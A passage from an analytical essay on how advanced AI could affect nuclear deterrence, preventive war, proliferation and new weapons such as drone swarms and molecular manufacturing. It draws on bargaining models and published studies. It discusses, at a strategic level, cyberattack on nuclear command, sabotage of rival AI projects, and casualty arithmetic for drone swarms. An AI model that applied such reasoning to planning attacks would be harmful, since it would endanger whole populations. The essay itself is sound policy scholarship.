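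AI could help an attacker most by finding flaws in the computers that carry warnings and orders. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to disrupt nuclear command, and also the hardest to assess. Delaying the response by a few minutes might be enough to let the rest of the attack succeed. But governments use several independent networks, and they can isolate the most important systems from outside connections. An attacker also couldn't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and the other side might take the intrusion for the start of a war.

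Even a successful attack on command systems might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters that may contain the prime minister's orders in case Britain is destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so it could retaliate even if its leaders were killed. Pimpale thinks Perimeter transferred launch authority to officers in a bunker, who could decide whether to fire.

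### The cost of stopping the survivors

Pimpale's economic argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to counter each dollar the other spends on weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the ratio is 10 to 1 and missile defence is uneconomic. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the ratio becomes 1 to 10, and the rival must spend ten times as much on each new missile as the defender spends to stop it.

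Missile defence would have to improve enormously. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of success. Firing four at each warhead would give about a 96% chance of stopping it, if the interceptors' failures were independent. The 44 would then be enough for only eleven warheads. Pimpale suggests adding thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space. At his illustrative prices, the space interceptors would cost $1 trillion today and $10 billion after a hundredfold fall in price.

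His own evidence doesn't support a hundredfold reduction. He examined the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spent 28–48% of their money on research and development, 21–22% on administration, and the remaining 31–51% on producing what they sold, including materials and physical labour. He expects AI to take over much of the research and administration. If AI made both free and changed nothing else, the companies' costs would fall only two- or threefold.

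Pimpale expects production to become cheaper too. A star tracker, a sensor that measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand dollars. The price is high because makers spread the costs of design and testing over few sales. Savings on design and testing could make a tenfold cost reduction possible. A hundredfold reduction would also require cutting production costs by a factor of roughly 30 to 50, which would probably take automated factories as well as automated engineers.

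Cheap interceptors would also have to cope with cheap decoys. Suppose each $1 million missile released 20 convincing decoys that cost $10,000 each. Its owner would spend $1.2 million, and the other side would need at least 21 interceptors, which would cost $2.1 million even at $100,000 each. The advantage would return to the missile's owner unless the other side could recognise the decoys or hit the missile before it released them. Winter-Levy thinks AI could help tell decoys from warheads, but rivals would hide or falsify the data needed to train it.

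A state could also bypass missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles. Fearon suggests that a threatened state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory. He doubts that a country that can't keep out drugs could keep out bombs. AI might improve border controls, but the defender would still have to stop every attempt, along its whole coastline and at all its ports.

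The attacker would also need a long lead in AI. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead would need two to five years to achieve a disarming capability, and he puts the American lead at about seven months. With a lead that short, the rival would have equally good AI long before the attacker had finished building. He expects the lead to grow as governments guard AI secrets more closely and AI speeds up its own development. His scenario, set in the mid-2030s, depends heavily on that expectation.

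### A plan that nobody can rehearse

Even if each part worked on its own, a leader would have to believe that they would all work together the first time. Fearon argues that thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right and that nobody could test the whole plan. AI could simulate it, but the simulations would depend on assumptions about hidden forces and a deceptive enemy. He doubts that anyone could reliably calculate the chance of success. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. Even a president who did might not stake the country's survival on it.

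This is a strong argument against a calculated attack, but it assumes that leaders recognise how little they know. Horowitz describes a cycle in how people trust new technologies. They expect too much at first, then often trust the technology too little after failures, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations eventually match what it can do. He thinks the danger is greatest during the first stage, when leaders might take chances in a crisis because they overestimate what AI surveillance can detect.

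Experience is unlikely to correct this error, because nobody can learn from repeated attempts to disarm Russia as armies learn from thousands of drone flights. If an AI system had proved good at finding ships and trucks, leaders might then trust it in a disarming strike, where it had no record.

Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely even if AI makes one more likely to succeed. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

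### Which obstacles would last

The obstacles would not disappear together:

| Task | What makes it difficult | What AI could improve soonest |
|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines | Physics, then the number of sensors | Analysis of sonar recordings |
| Finding mobile launchers | Cost of constant coverage, delay before a strike lands | Analysis of images and signals |
| Destroying silos | Time, since the missiles may leave first | Accuracy of missiles |
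| Defeating launch on warning | Secret and isolated systems | Discovery of software flaws |
| Stopping surviving missiles | Cost, years of construction, decoys | Design of cheaper interceptors |

The tasks that depend on software could become easier within months. Winter-Levy points out that a sudden improvement in the analysis of existing intelligence would be almost invisible to rivals, whereas they would see a country filling the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile defence. A secret advance would give rivals less time to respond, but it would not be enough on its own to counter submarines or surviving missiles.

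An attacker must complete all these tasks at about the same time, so the slowest determines when a strike becomes possible. Against Russia or China, the slowest is probably finding submarines or building missile defences. AI that only speeds up thinking is therefore unlikely to make a disarming strike against them reliable. An industrial explosion would be a greater threat, because it could supply both sensors and interceptors in huge numbers. Even then, the result would depend on whether one country grew much faster than its rivals. Horowitz accepts that his reassuring assessment would weaken if AI, batteries, communications and weapons all advanced faster than most experts expect.

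Smaller arsenals are more exposed. Britain relies entirely on submarines, so a breakthrough in finding them would undermine its whole deterrent. North Korea has far fewer missiles than Russia, so a much smaller defence might stop any missiles that survived a first strike. But such a defence would still be expensive. Winter-Levy cites about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles.

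### More nuclear states

AI might also help more countries acquire nuclear weapons, which nine states now have. Here too, some states try to hide what others try to find, but in this case better detection makes the world safer. Satellites that expose a rival's mobile launchers might also expose a secret uranium plant.

Inspectors concentrate on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, which usually requires large facilities, because a team can assemble a bomb in a small laboratory. Inspectors have missed programmes, including much of Iraq's, which was discovered in 1991. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, fear that AI could replace scarce specialists and, combined with 3D printing, make a programme smaller and easier to hide. AI could also help inspectors analyse satellite images and trade records. But companies improve general-purpose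 AI continuously, while governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis.

Allison and Herzog model this race with two scores, *P* for the ability to hide a programme and *D* for the ability to detect one. Their key quantity, the Relative Advantage Index, is the difference:

*RAI* = *P* − *D*

*P* starts at 20 and *D* at 50, so the index starts at −30. These are abstract scores rather than measurements. *P* then rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, and *D* rises in two steps to 59. The chance of detecting a programme is

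0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × *RAI*)).

At −30, detection is almost certain. The chance of detection is 55% when the scores are equal and falls to 10% once hiding is well ahead.

Allison and Herzog assume that states make 0.05 secret attempts a year, or one every twenty years. They get this figure by giving each of about ten technologically advanced states a 0.5% chance of making an attempt each year. They then multiply the rate of attempts by the chance of escaping detection and add up the results over ten years to get *R*, the expected number of undetected attempts in the decade.

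*R* is the average number of undetected attempts, not a probability. As with independent attackers, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*R*), so an *R* of 0.4 means a 33% chance.

| Progress in hiding | Initial doubling time | Hiding overtakes detection after | Expected undetected attempts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 6.3 years | 0.17 | 16% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 23% |
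| Transformative AI | 7 months | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 33% |

The last scenario is already close to the model's limit. States make half an attempt per decade on average and inspectors always catch at least 10% of them, so *R* can't exceed 0.45 unless the rate of attempts rises. Allison and Herzog therefore also let that rate rise up to fourfold when hiding is far ahead of detection. In the fastest scenario, the expected number of undetected attempts then reaches 1.44, and the chance of at least one is 76%.

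They also test a crash programme of three large improvements in detection. With limited AI, it reduces the expected number from 0.17 to 0.003. With transformative AI and a constant rate of attempts, it reduces the number only from 0.40 to 0.39. This follows largely from the assumptions, since the programme raises *D* only to 82, while *P* quickly approaches 120. If inspectors could also use AI to improve continuously, the result might be very different.

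The shortest doubling time is the most doubtful input. Allison and Herzog took it from the pace at which some AI capabilities have improved, but better answers to technical questions don't make an enrichment plant easier to hide by the same amount. The ceiling on *P* allows for eventual physical limits, but not for earlier delays in obtaining materials and equipment. The model is more useful for comparing policies than for estimating the danger. In their tests, the results depended strongly on how many more states would try to build a bomb if they expected to escape detection, so security guarantees that made states want one less could matter as much as better sensors.

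A state that hid its attempt to build a nuclear weapon would still have to finish one, and its arsenal would probably be small at first. The risk of global catastrophe from its use would depend on whether larger powers joined in and whether smoke from burning cities caused a nuclear winter. But each new nuclear state adds more possible nuclear conflicts. Nine states form 36 pairs, and a tenth would make 45, though most pairs are not enemies. The tenth state might also have only a few weapons in places its rivals could find, which would make it one of the easiest to disarm with a first strike.

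## Arms races and preventive war

A technology can cause a war before it works, or even if it never works. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage in five years has a reason to act before then, while it can still fight or bargain as an equal. A disarming strike on Russia or China may remain infeasible for a long time, but Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that peace depends on what leaders expect a technology to do, regardless of what it can do.

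### Why rational states fight

Analyses of arms races usually start with the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. If the United States builds a missile defence against North Korea, Chinese leaders may worry that it would also stop China's missiles, and respond by building more. American leaders may then see the new missiles as a sign of aggression. Sarah Kreps, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, argues that the problem arises because neither side can tell defensive measures from offensive ones, so each assumes the worst. AI makes this distinction harder to draw. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a data centre is being used to run a chatbot or to search for flaws in an enemy's warning system.

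Fearon (1995) pointed out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that, because war destroys lives and property, some division of what the two sides want would always leave both better off than fighting. If one country has an 80% chance of winning, the other could hand over about 80% of what is at stake, and both would avoid the destruction. A good explanation of war therefore has to show why leaders fail to reach such a bargain, and Fearon found two that do.

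One is private information. Each government knows its own strength better than its rival does, and has reason to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders had good intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much their own army had improved. The Russians thought Japan would not dare to attack, and refused to compromise. Japan could not correct the mistake, because claims alone would not have convinced the Russians and explaining its plans would have helped them prepare. A government that had used AI to break into a rival's command network would face the same difficulty, since the rival would repair any flaw it learned about. Rendall and colleagues add that two states might both go to war expecting to win, one of them unaware that hackers were already inside its systems.

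The other explanation is the commitment problem. Two states may agree about who is stronger and know of a bargain that both prefer to war, but still fight because one of them would later have reason to break the bargain and nobody could enforce it. Fearon uses this to explain preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival can dictate terms. The declining state may attack even if it does not expect its rival to do so.

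In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia could have promised to respect Austria-Hungary's interests in the Balkans, but it would have had strong reason to break the promise once it was more powerful, so the promise would have had little value. Fearon doubts that this problem caused the First World War by itself but thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk a world war.

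*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both explanations to AI and treats the commitment problem as the more serious. It estimates a more than 50% chance that a country would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a position no rival could resist, if it alone had superintelligence. Nobody could then punish that country for breaking earlier promises. The estimate is a personal judgement, and the difficulty of disarming a nuclear power counts against it.

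### A worked example

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war even when neither side has secrets. A simplified version of its model, with invented numbers, illustrates how this happens.

Two states divide something worth 1 in every period, such as influence over a region. Both value a benefit in the next period at 0.9 times the same benefit now, so receiving 1 in every period forever is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. The example spreads the costs of war evenly over all periods.

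Suppose the declining state would win a war now with probability 0.5, and war would reduce its payoff by 0.1 per period. Fighting is then worth (0.5 − 0.1) × 10, or 4. From the next period on, its probability of winning will be only 0.1, and the rival's will be 0.9. If war also reduces the rival's payoff by 0.1 per period, the rival could then secure 0.8 per period by fighting. It will not settle for less, so it cannot credibly promise the declining state more than 0.2 per period. The best possible peace therefore gives the declining state everything in the present period and 0.2 in each later one, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 10, or 2.8. Fighting is worth more, so the declining state attacks. An equal split for ever would have been worth 5 to each side, but the rival could not commit to keeping it.

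In general, let *p*₁ be the declining state's chance of winning now and *p*₂ its chance later. Let *c* be its cost of war, *k* the rival's cost, and δ the discount factor, here 0.9. The declining state fights if

(*p*₁ − *c*) ÷ (1 − δ) > 1 + δ × (*p*₂ + *k*) ÷ (1 − δ).

The table shows what happens when the size of the fall, its speed or the cost of war changes.

| Declining state's chance of winning | Its cost of war | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can offer | Result |
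|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in one period | 0.1 | 4 | 2.8 | War |
| Falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in one period | 0.1 | 4 | 5.5 | Peace possible |
| Falls from 0.5 to 0.1 over four periods | 0.1 | 4 | 4.75 | Peace possible |
| Falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in one period | 0.6 | −1 | 2.8 | Fighting never pays |

The 5.5 is an upper limit, so a peaceful deal is possible but not certain. In Fearon's version of the problem, the rising state sets the terms and leaves its rival only what the rival could get by fighting, 0.3 per period after the smaller fall. Peace is then worth 3.7, slightly less than 4, so even the smaller fall leads to war.

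Spreading the large fall over four periods helps because the rival can let the declining state keep everything until the fall is complete. A technology explosion would instead compress several periods of decline into one.

Nuclear retaliation could easily raise the cost of war to 0.6. Fighting would then be worth (0.5 − 0.6) × 10, or −1, which is worse than giving up everything without a fight. But the model measures cost relative to the stakes, and leaders who thought their country's survival was in question would find the same destruction easier to justify. They might also choose something short of war, such as sabotage. If sabotage had a one-in-six chance of provoking a war that cost 0.6, its expected cost would be only 0.1.

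An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem during a crisis, because a state that waits gives that advantage to its enemy. In Fearon's model, no stable peace exists if going first raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Suppose a state would win with probability 0.7 if it struck first and 0.3 if its enemy did. Combined costs of 0.2 would then be too low to keep the peace, because the difference is 0.4. If each side's costs were 0.6, the combined 1.2 would exceed any possible first-strike advantage, since two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Bostrom's "safe first strike" is so dangerous because it both improves the attacker's odds and removes most of the attacker's costs. Fearon doubts that leaders often reason this way, or that they did in 1914, and thinks first-strike advantages mainly make other disputes harder to settle.

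### Would anyone fight over AI?

Rendall and colleagues see war as one danger of a race to superintelligence, but they give several reasons to doubt that anyone would start a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they may have no reliable way to destroy a rival's AI programme. China and the United States also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop research that looks harmless.

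Disbelief is the weakest of these protections, because it lasts only until the evidence becomes convincing. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and might do so again to stop a rival gaining a decisive advantage. A war could also begin over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The United States and China already dispute the island's status, and an AI race would give them another reason to fight over it.

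Rendall and colleagues also question whether the United States and China are racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China's leaders, at least in public, do not act as if they were trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese race for dominance almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. But the story could become true if American leaders acted on it and Chinese leaders felt they had to respond.

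To avoid this, Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing research on AI safety. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and every country has a similar interest in its rivals keeping control of their AI.

### Deterrence by sabotage

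Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a more confrontational proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They describe a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, for instance by cyberattack. As with nuclear deterrence, the threat is supposed to make the attack unnecessary. They deny advocating attacks but suggest ways to make the standoff stable.

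The idea fits the bargaining model well, because a declining state has less reason to start a war now if it can easily use sabotage to stop its rival from pulling ahead later. It is unclear, however, whether sabotage would remain easy.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the proposal into three steps, assuming the United States leads in AI. First, Chinese leaders must expect American superintelligence to leave China nearly powerless, which Delaney thinks is 70% likely. Second, they must delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage (60%). Third, the United States must back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that all three steps hold.

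The other 75% includes harmless cases in which China sees no threat, but also the most dangerous case, in which China carries out the sabotage and the United States refuses to back down, so the 25% is not the probability of peace. On Delaney's figures, the chance of such a confrontation is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%. It might stop well short of nuclear war, but Delaney's list of possible attacks ranges from hacking to assassinations, missile strikes and nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would destroy electronics across the country.

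Critics also complain that sabotage has no clear trigger. Everybody recognises a nuclear attack, but AI improves continuously, and the leading country could add computing power in steps too small to provoke a response. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. Russian pilots don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, but they still have reason to be careful. Sabotage might also fail if the leading country moved its computers underground or spread training over many sites. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff may be the default, but that its stability is very uncertain and would require each side to be able to see and disrupt what the other is doing.

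Delaney observes that these requirements might lead a supporter of the standoff to want remote data centres with less than the best computer security, so that a rival could watch them and attack without killing many people. But weaker security would make it easier to steal a model and remove its safeguards, which could help the small groups that might use AI to make a pathogen.

### Faster arrival and shorter leads

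Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the long approach to AGI, when governments cannot tell how close their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet leaders knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster approach would shorten this period of uncertainty, provided governments could follow one another's progress through test results, computing power and energy use. Once AGI existed, it might help leaders predict how a rval would react to sanctions or a blockade. Governments using similar simulations might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move.

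Miles Brundage, in the same collection, fears the speed of development itself, because competitors skimp on safety to be first. Kreps admits that openness is also hard to sustain, since a state that reveals its progress is at a disadvantage if its rival does not. In 2025 she assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it comes sooner, the murky period may be shorter but no clearer, since companies can withhold their strongest models.

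Even with perfect openness, Kreps's argument would address only private information as a cause of war. Both states in the worked example know everything, and the sudden shift in power still leads to war. A faster arrival could therefore remove the risk of war from private information while increasing the risk from sudden shifts in power.

A small lead would ease both problems. Rendall and colleagues report the view that spying would make any advantage short-lived, and Delaney adds that a country confident it could catch up, or steal its rival's models, would have little reason to attack. In the worked example, that country's chance of winning might fall only to 0.4, rather than to 0.1.

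But a copied model is less useful to a country with fewer chips to run it on. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced AI chip China could buy under licence. He also said China was probably many years behind in building its own chip technologies. Bessent was defending American export policy, so his estimate is not neutral. If he is right, spies could close the gap in software but leave most of the gap in power.

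Fearon's theory suggests that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength, as European powers did when they took territory and let their rivals make compensating gains. The United States could in principle share chips, or the wealth that AI creates. Sharing wealth seems safer, because chips might help a rival overtake the United States and would give more actors dangerous capabilities.

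### Machines in nuclear command

A government that feared for its deterrent could also make its weapons easier to fire, and *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes several ways to do this. The government could allow more people to order a launch, so that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. It could build a "dead hand", a system that launches automatically, perhaps when people stop sending it a coded order not to. A weak state might even threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile in place and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. These measures make retaliation more certain but also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

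Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions would appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. They cite the Soviet Union's Perimeter system as a precedent, but Pimpale believes that officers made the final choice, which would make Perimeter a poor example. AI might decide more rationally than frightened people, but it might also miss things that people grasp intuitively, repeat biases in its training data or fall for an enemy's deception. Rendall and colleagues cite Kenneth Payne's suggestion that an AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

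Time to check an alarm is valuable because most alarms are false. Suppose a warning system detects every attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. Only about 1% of alarms are then real, and officers should wait for more evidence. If the chance of attack rose to 1% a day in a severe crisis, about 99% of alarms would be real. But cyberattacks and nervous troop movements might also raise the rate of false alarms to one day in 100, and leaders would then have to decide how to respond when only half the alarms were real.

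Keeping a person in charge does not give that person more time to decide. If a submarine near the coast launched missiles, a president with three minutes left could do little except accept or reject a machine's recommendation. AI could save some time by checking sensor readings faster, but Rendall and colleagues warn that leaders may come to rely too much on its judgement.

### What the United States and China have agreed

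American and Chinese leaders have begun to discuss these dangers. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had resisted saying so publicly until then, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the declaration was not a formal agreement. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* reports that little further cooperation had followed by the spring of 2026.

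After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House made no formal announcement at first, though Trump and Bessent confirmed the plan informally (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). In September the United States announced a dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026).

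The military understanding is much less definite. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Bessent described their agreement on television the next day. AsiaOne quotes him as saying first that people should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Only the first version would clearly restrict drones that choose their own targets. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. No written statement after the talks mentioned it, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

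Both governments have good reason to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, since neither wants a machine to start a war by mistake. But the understanding does not cover the seven other states that have nuclear weapons. It also does not limit how powerful either country's AI may become, so it does not address the commitment problem.

A limit would be very hard to verify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Kreps, point out that nuclear programmes need distinctive facilities, whereas military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors would have to examine both countries' military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies instead agree to make military AI recognisable, for example with special hardware or watermarks. Inspectors could use such marks to identify military systems, but not to judge how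 close a civilian laboratory was to superintelligence.

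## Weapons that do not yet exist

Governments can negotiate over weapons they know about, but a technology explosion might also produce weapons that nobody has built. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse list engineered pathogens, swarms of tiny drones, factories that assemble products molecule by molecule, and nuclear arsenals far larger than today's. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, expects drones to become dangerous sooner than nanoweapons or advanced nuclear arms, though the report describes its scores as initial intuitions.

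### Drone swarms

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate to carry out a task. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth could fit inside a single large aircraft hangar, so somebody might build them quickly and in secret.

They give each drone a space of 4 × 4 × 2 cm but record this as 16 cubic centimetres instead of 32. At the correct size, the ten billion drones they allow for would fill 320,000 cubic metres, while the hangar they use as an example holds about 260,000. Even one drone for each of the 8.3 billion people alive would take up about 266,000 cubic metres, slightly more than the hangar holds. The error hardly matters, because anyone who could build billions of drones could also store them in more than one hangar.

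Building the drones would be much harder than storing them. The world's factories make about 1.2 billion smartphones a year, and at that rate 8.3 billion drones would take seven years. A production line that finished one drone every second would need 263 years, and a thousand such lines would need about three months. An industrial explosion could supply the lines, but a thousand of them would be difficult to hide, along with the factories making the drones' batteries and explosives.

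Powering such small drones is another problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that agile winged drones can already be as small as a bumblebee, and cite a robot that Kim and colleagues built at MIT. It could hover for about 1,000 seconds but drew its electricity through a wire. The Black Hornet 3, a reconnaissance drone that soldiers carry, has a battery, but it weighs 33 grams, is about 17 centimetres long and flies for up to 25 minutes without a weapon.

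A beetle-sized drone that could fly at 5 metres a second for ten minutes would travel 3 kilometres in still air and make no progress against a breeze of the same speed. Drones released from one place could therefore reach people within an area of about 28 square kilometres. If people lived on only a tenth of the world's ice-free land, which is 13 million square kilometres, an attacker would need at least 460,000 release points to reach everyone. Delivering the drones to those points would take an enormous fleet of trucks, aircraft or missiles.

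Each drone would then have to find a person and get close enough to kill. Nobody could steer billions of drones by hand, so the drones would have to choose their own targets. A closed window or an insect screen might stop many of them. But if an attacker launched one drone for every person on Earth and only 10% succeeded, they would still kill 830 million people, enough for a global catastrophe. If it took 20 drones to kill one person, the same death toll would require 16.6 billion drones.

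The swarms that armies have used so far are tiny by comparison. According to Kallenborn's *Swarming Drones*, Israel became the first state to use one in combat in May 2021. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units were using software that let a few drones, usually three, decide among themselves when to strike after a person had chosen the target area. Displays in China have flown more than 10,000 drones at once, but on pre-programmed routes. Kallenborn writes that getting drones to collaborate and drop bombs is no longer novel, and that the algorithms are easy to share. Swarms that combine drones of different sizes, or that can easily add and lose members, are still unusual.

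Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of unconventional weapons, argued for the Modern War Institute at West Point that governments should classify armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction because a large enough swarm can exceed any casualty threshold. *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, an announcement of his talk at the terrorism research centre START, compares swarms to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and possibly small nuclear weapons. Weber (2023), in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence*, agrees that autonomous weapons could cause mass destruction, and accuses armed forces and arms companies of playing this down by presenting the weapons as precise and clean.

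Kallenborn thinks swarms are unlikely to do as much harm as most major nuclear weapons. In *The U.S. Army's New Weapon of Mass Destruction*, published in The National Interest, he adds that the available defences make swarms less suitable than nuclear weapons for deterrence.

Enough rifles could exceed any casualty threshold, so the threshold argument does not distinguish autonomous swarms from rifles. A better reason to treat swarms differently is that every rifle needs somebody willing to fire it. A government whose soldiers would refuse to massacre a city might need only a few technicians to launch a swarm.

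Unlike pathogens, drones do not replicate. If each drone cost $100 and it took 20 to kill one person, a group with $10 million could kill about 5,000 people. That is more than the 9/11 attacks killed, but a global catastrophe, in which a tenth of humanity dies, would take about 166,000 times as many deaths. On these figures, only a state, or someone with a state's industrial capacity, could kill that many people with drones.

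### Molecular manufacturing

The cost of a drone would matter much less if factories could assemble almost anything from cheap chemicals. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, proposed a way to do this in a 1981 paper and developed it in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and *Nanosystems* (1992). Tiny machines would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right position to bond with a growing product, adding a few atoms at a time. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this atomically precise manufacturing.

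In Scientific American in 2001, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley attacked the idea of machines that build things atom by atom. He calculated that even at a billion atoms a second, one machine would take about 19 million years to make an ounce of material. A useful factory would need a vast number of machines, and the obvious way to get them is to have the machines copy themselves, which is also what would make the technology frightening.

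Smalley did not think the machines could work. A chemical reaction involves perhaps a dozen atoms moving together, and he argued that controlling them would require a separate manipulator for each. The manipulators are also made of atoms, so there would not be room for them all. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom bonds to the manipulator and does not detach at the right moment.

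Drexler answered that he had never proposed a finger for every atom. His machine would bring one reactive molecule to the right place, where it would react by ordinary chemistry. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in living cells, already work in roughly this way. In an exchange published by Chemical & Engineering News in 2003, Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, which limits what they can make, and that such machines could never produce steel or a silicon chip. Drexler said that his factories would use conveyors and positioning arms instead of a liquid.

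Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because ribosomes exist and Smalley was attacking a design Drexler had not proposed. In 1999 Lee and Ho, at Cornell University, had also used the tip of a microscope to bond a single carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom. But Smalley's point about water is still relevant, because nobody has shown that a general-purpose molecular machine can build hard materials. Nor has anyone found a practical way to make the first such machine. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems might become.

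The best-known fear about nanotechnology is runaway self-replication, or "grey goo", in which escaped machines turn living things into more machines. A replicator that weighed as much as a bacterium would need about 100 doublings to weigh roughly as much as all life on Earth, which would take about four days at one doubling an hour. Bacteria also double quickly, but they run out of food and other organisms eat them.

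*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (Robert Freitas, 2000) estimates some of the physical limits on tiny self-replicating machines that consume living matter. The replicators would need energy and the right chemical elements, they could spread only so fast, and taking living matter apart would release heat. Freitas assumed about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they converted. He calculated that replicators working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need around 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster replicators would give off more heat, so people would notice them sooner.

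This makes a sudden, unnoticed end to all life implausible, but it protects people less than it seems to. Humans make up only about 0.01% of living matter, so replicators that attacked only people would release very little heat. Freitas's conclusion also depends on somebody watching and having a defence ready.

An accident of this kind now looks unlikely for a different reason. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), Phoenix and Drexler argued that a molecular factory could be a fixed machine that cannot move about, live off natural materials or evolve, so nobody would need to build free-living replicators to get the economic benefits. They were more worried about deliberate weapons, which would be easier to build than replicators and would attract more investment. A factory that could print drones and missiles cheaply would remove most of the industrial obstacles to a giant swarm. MacAskill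 and Moorhouse add that such a factory might make mirror bacteria or artificial viruses.

Protein design has made the early steps look more feasible. In 1981, when nobody could reliably design a protein, Drexler suggested that engineers might begin with designed proteins and use them to build better tools. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for learning how to design them. In 2022 his laboratory reported protein parts that fit together like an axle and a rotor, but these parts turn at random and do not make a motor. The proteins that OpenAI's models designed in 2026 were meant only to stick to a target, and most failed. All this work still involves the soft materials and water that Smalley described. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect nanotechnology to come late in a technology explosion.

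### Much larger nuclear arsenals

Building more nuclear weapons would take more factories but no new physics. In an industrial explosion, uranium mines, enrichment plants and missile factories could multiply along with the rest of industry. If output doubled every year, a country could build warheads ten times as fast after just over three years while spending the same share of its income.

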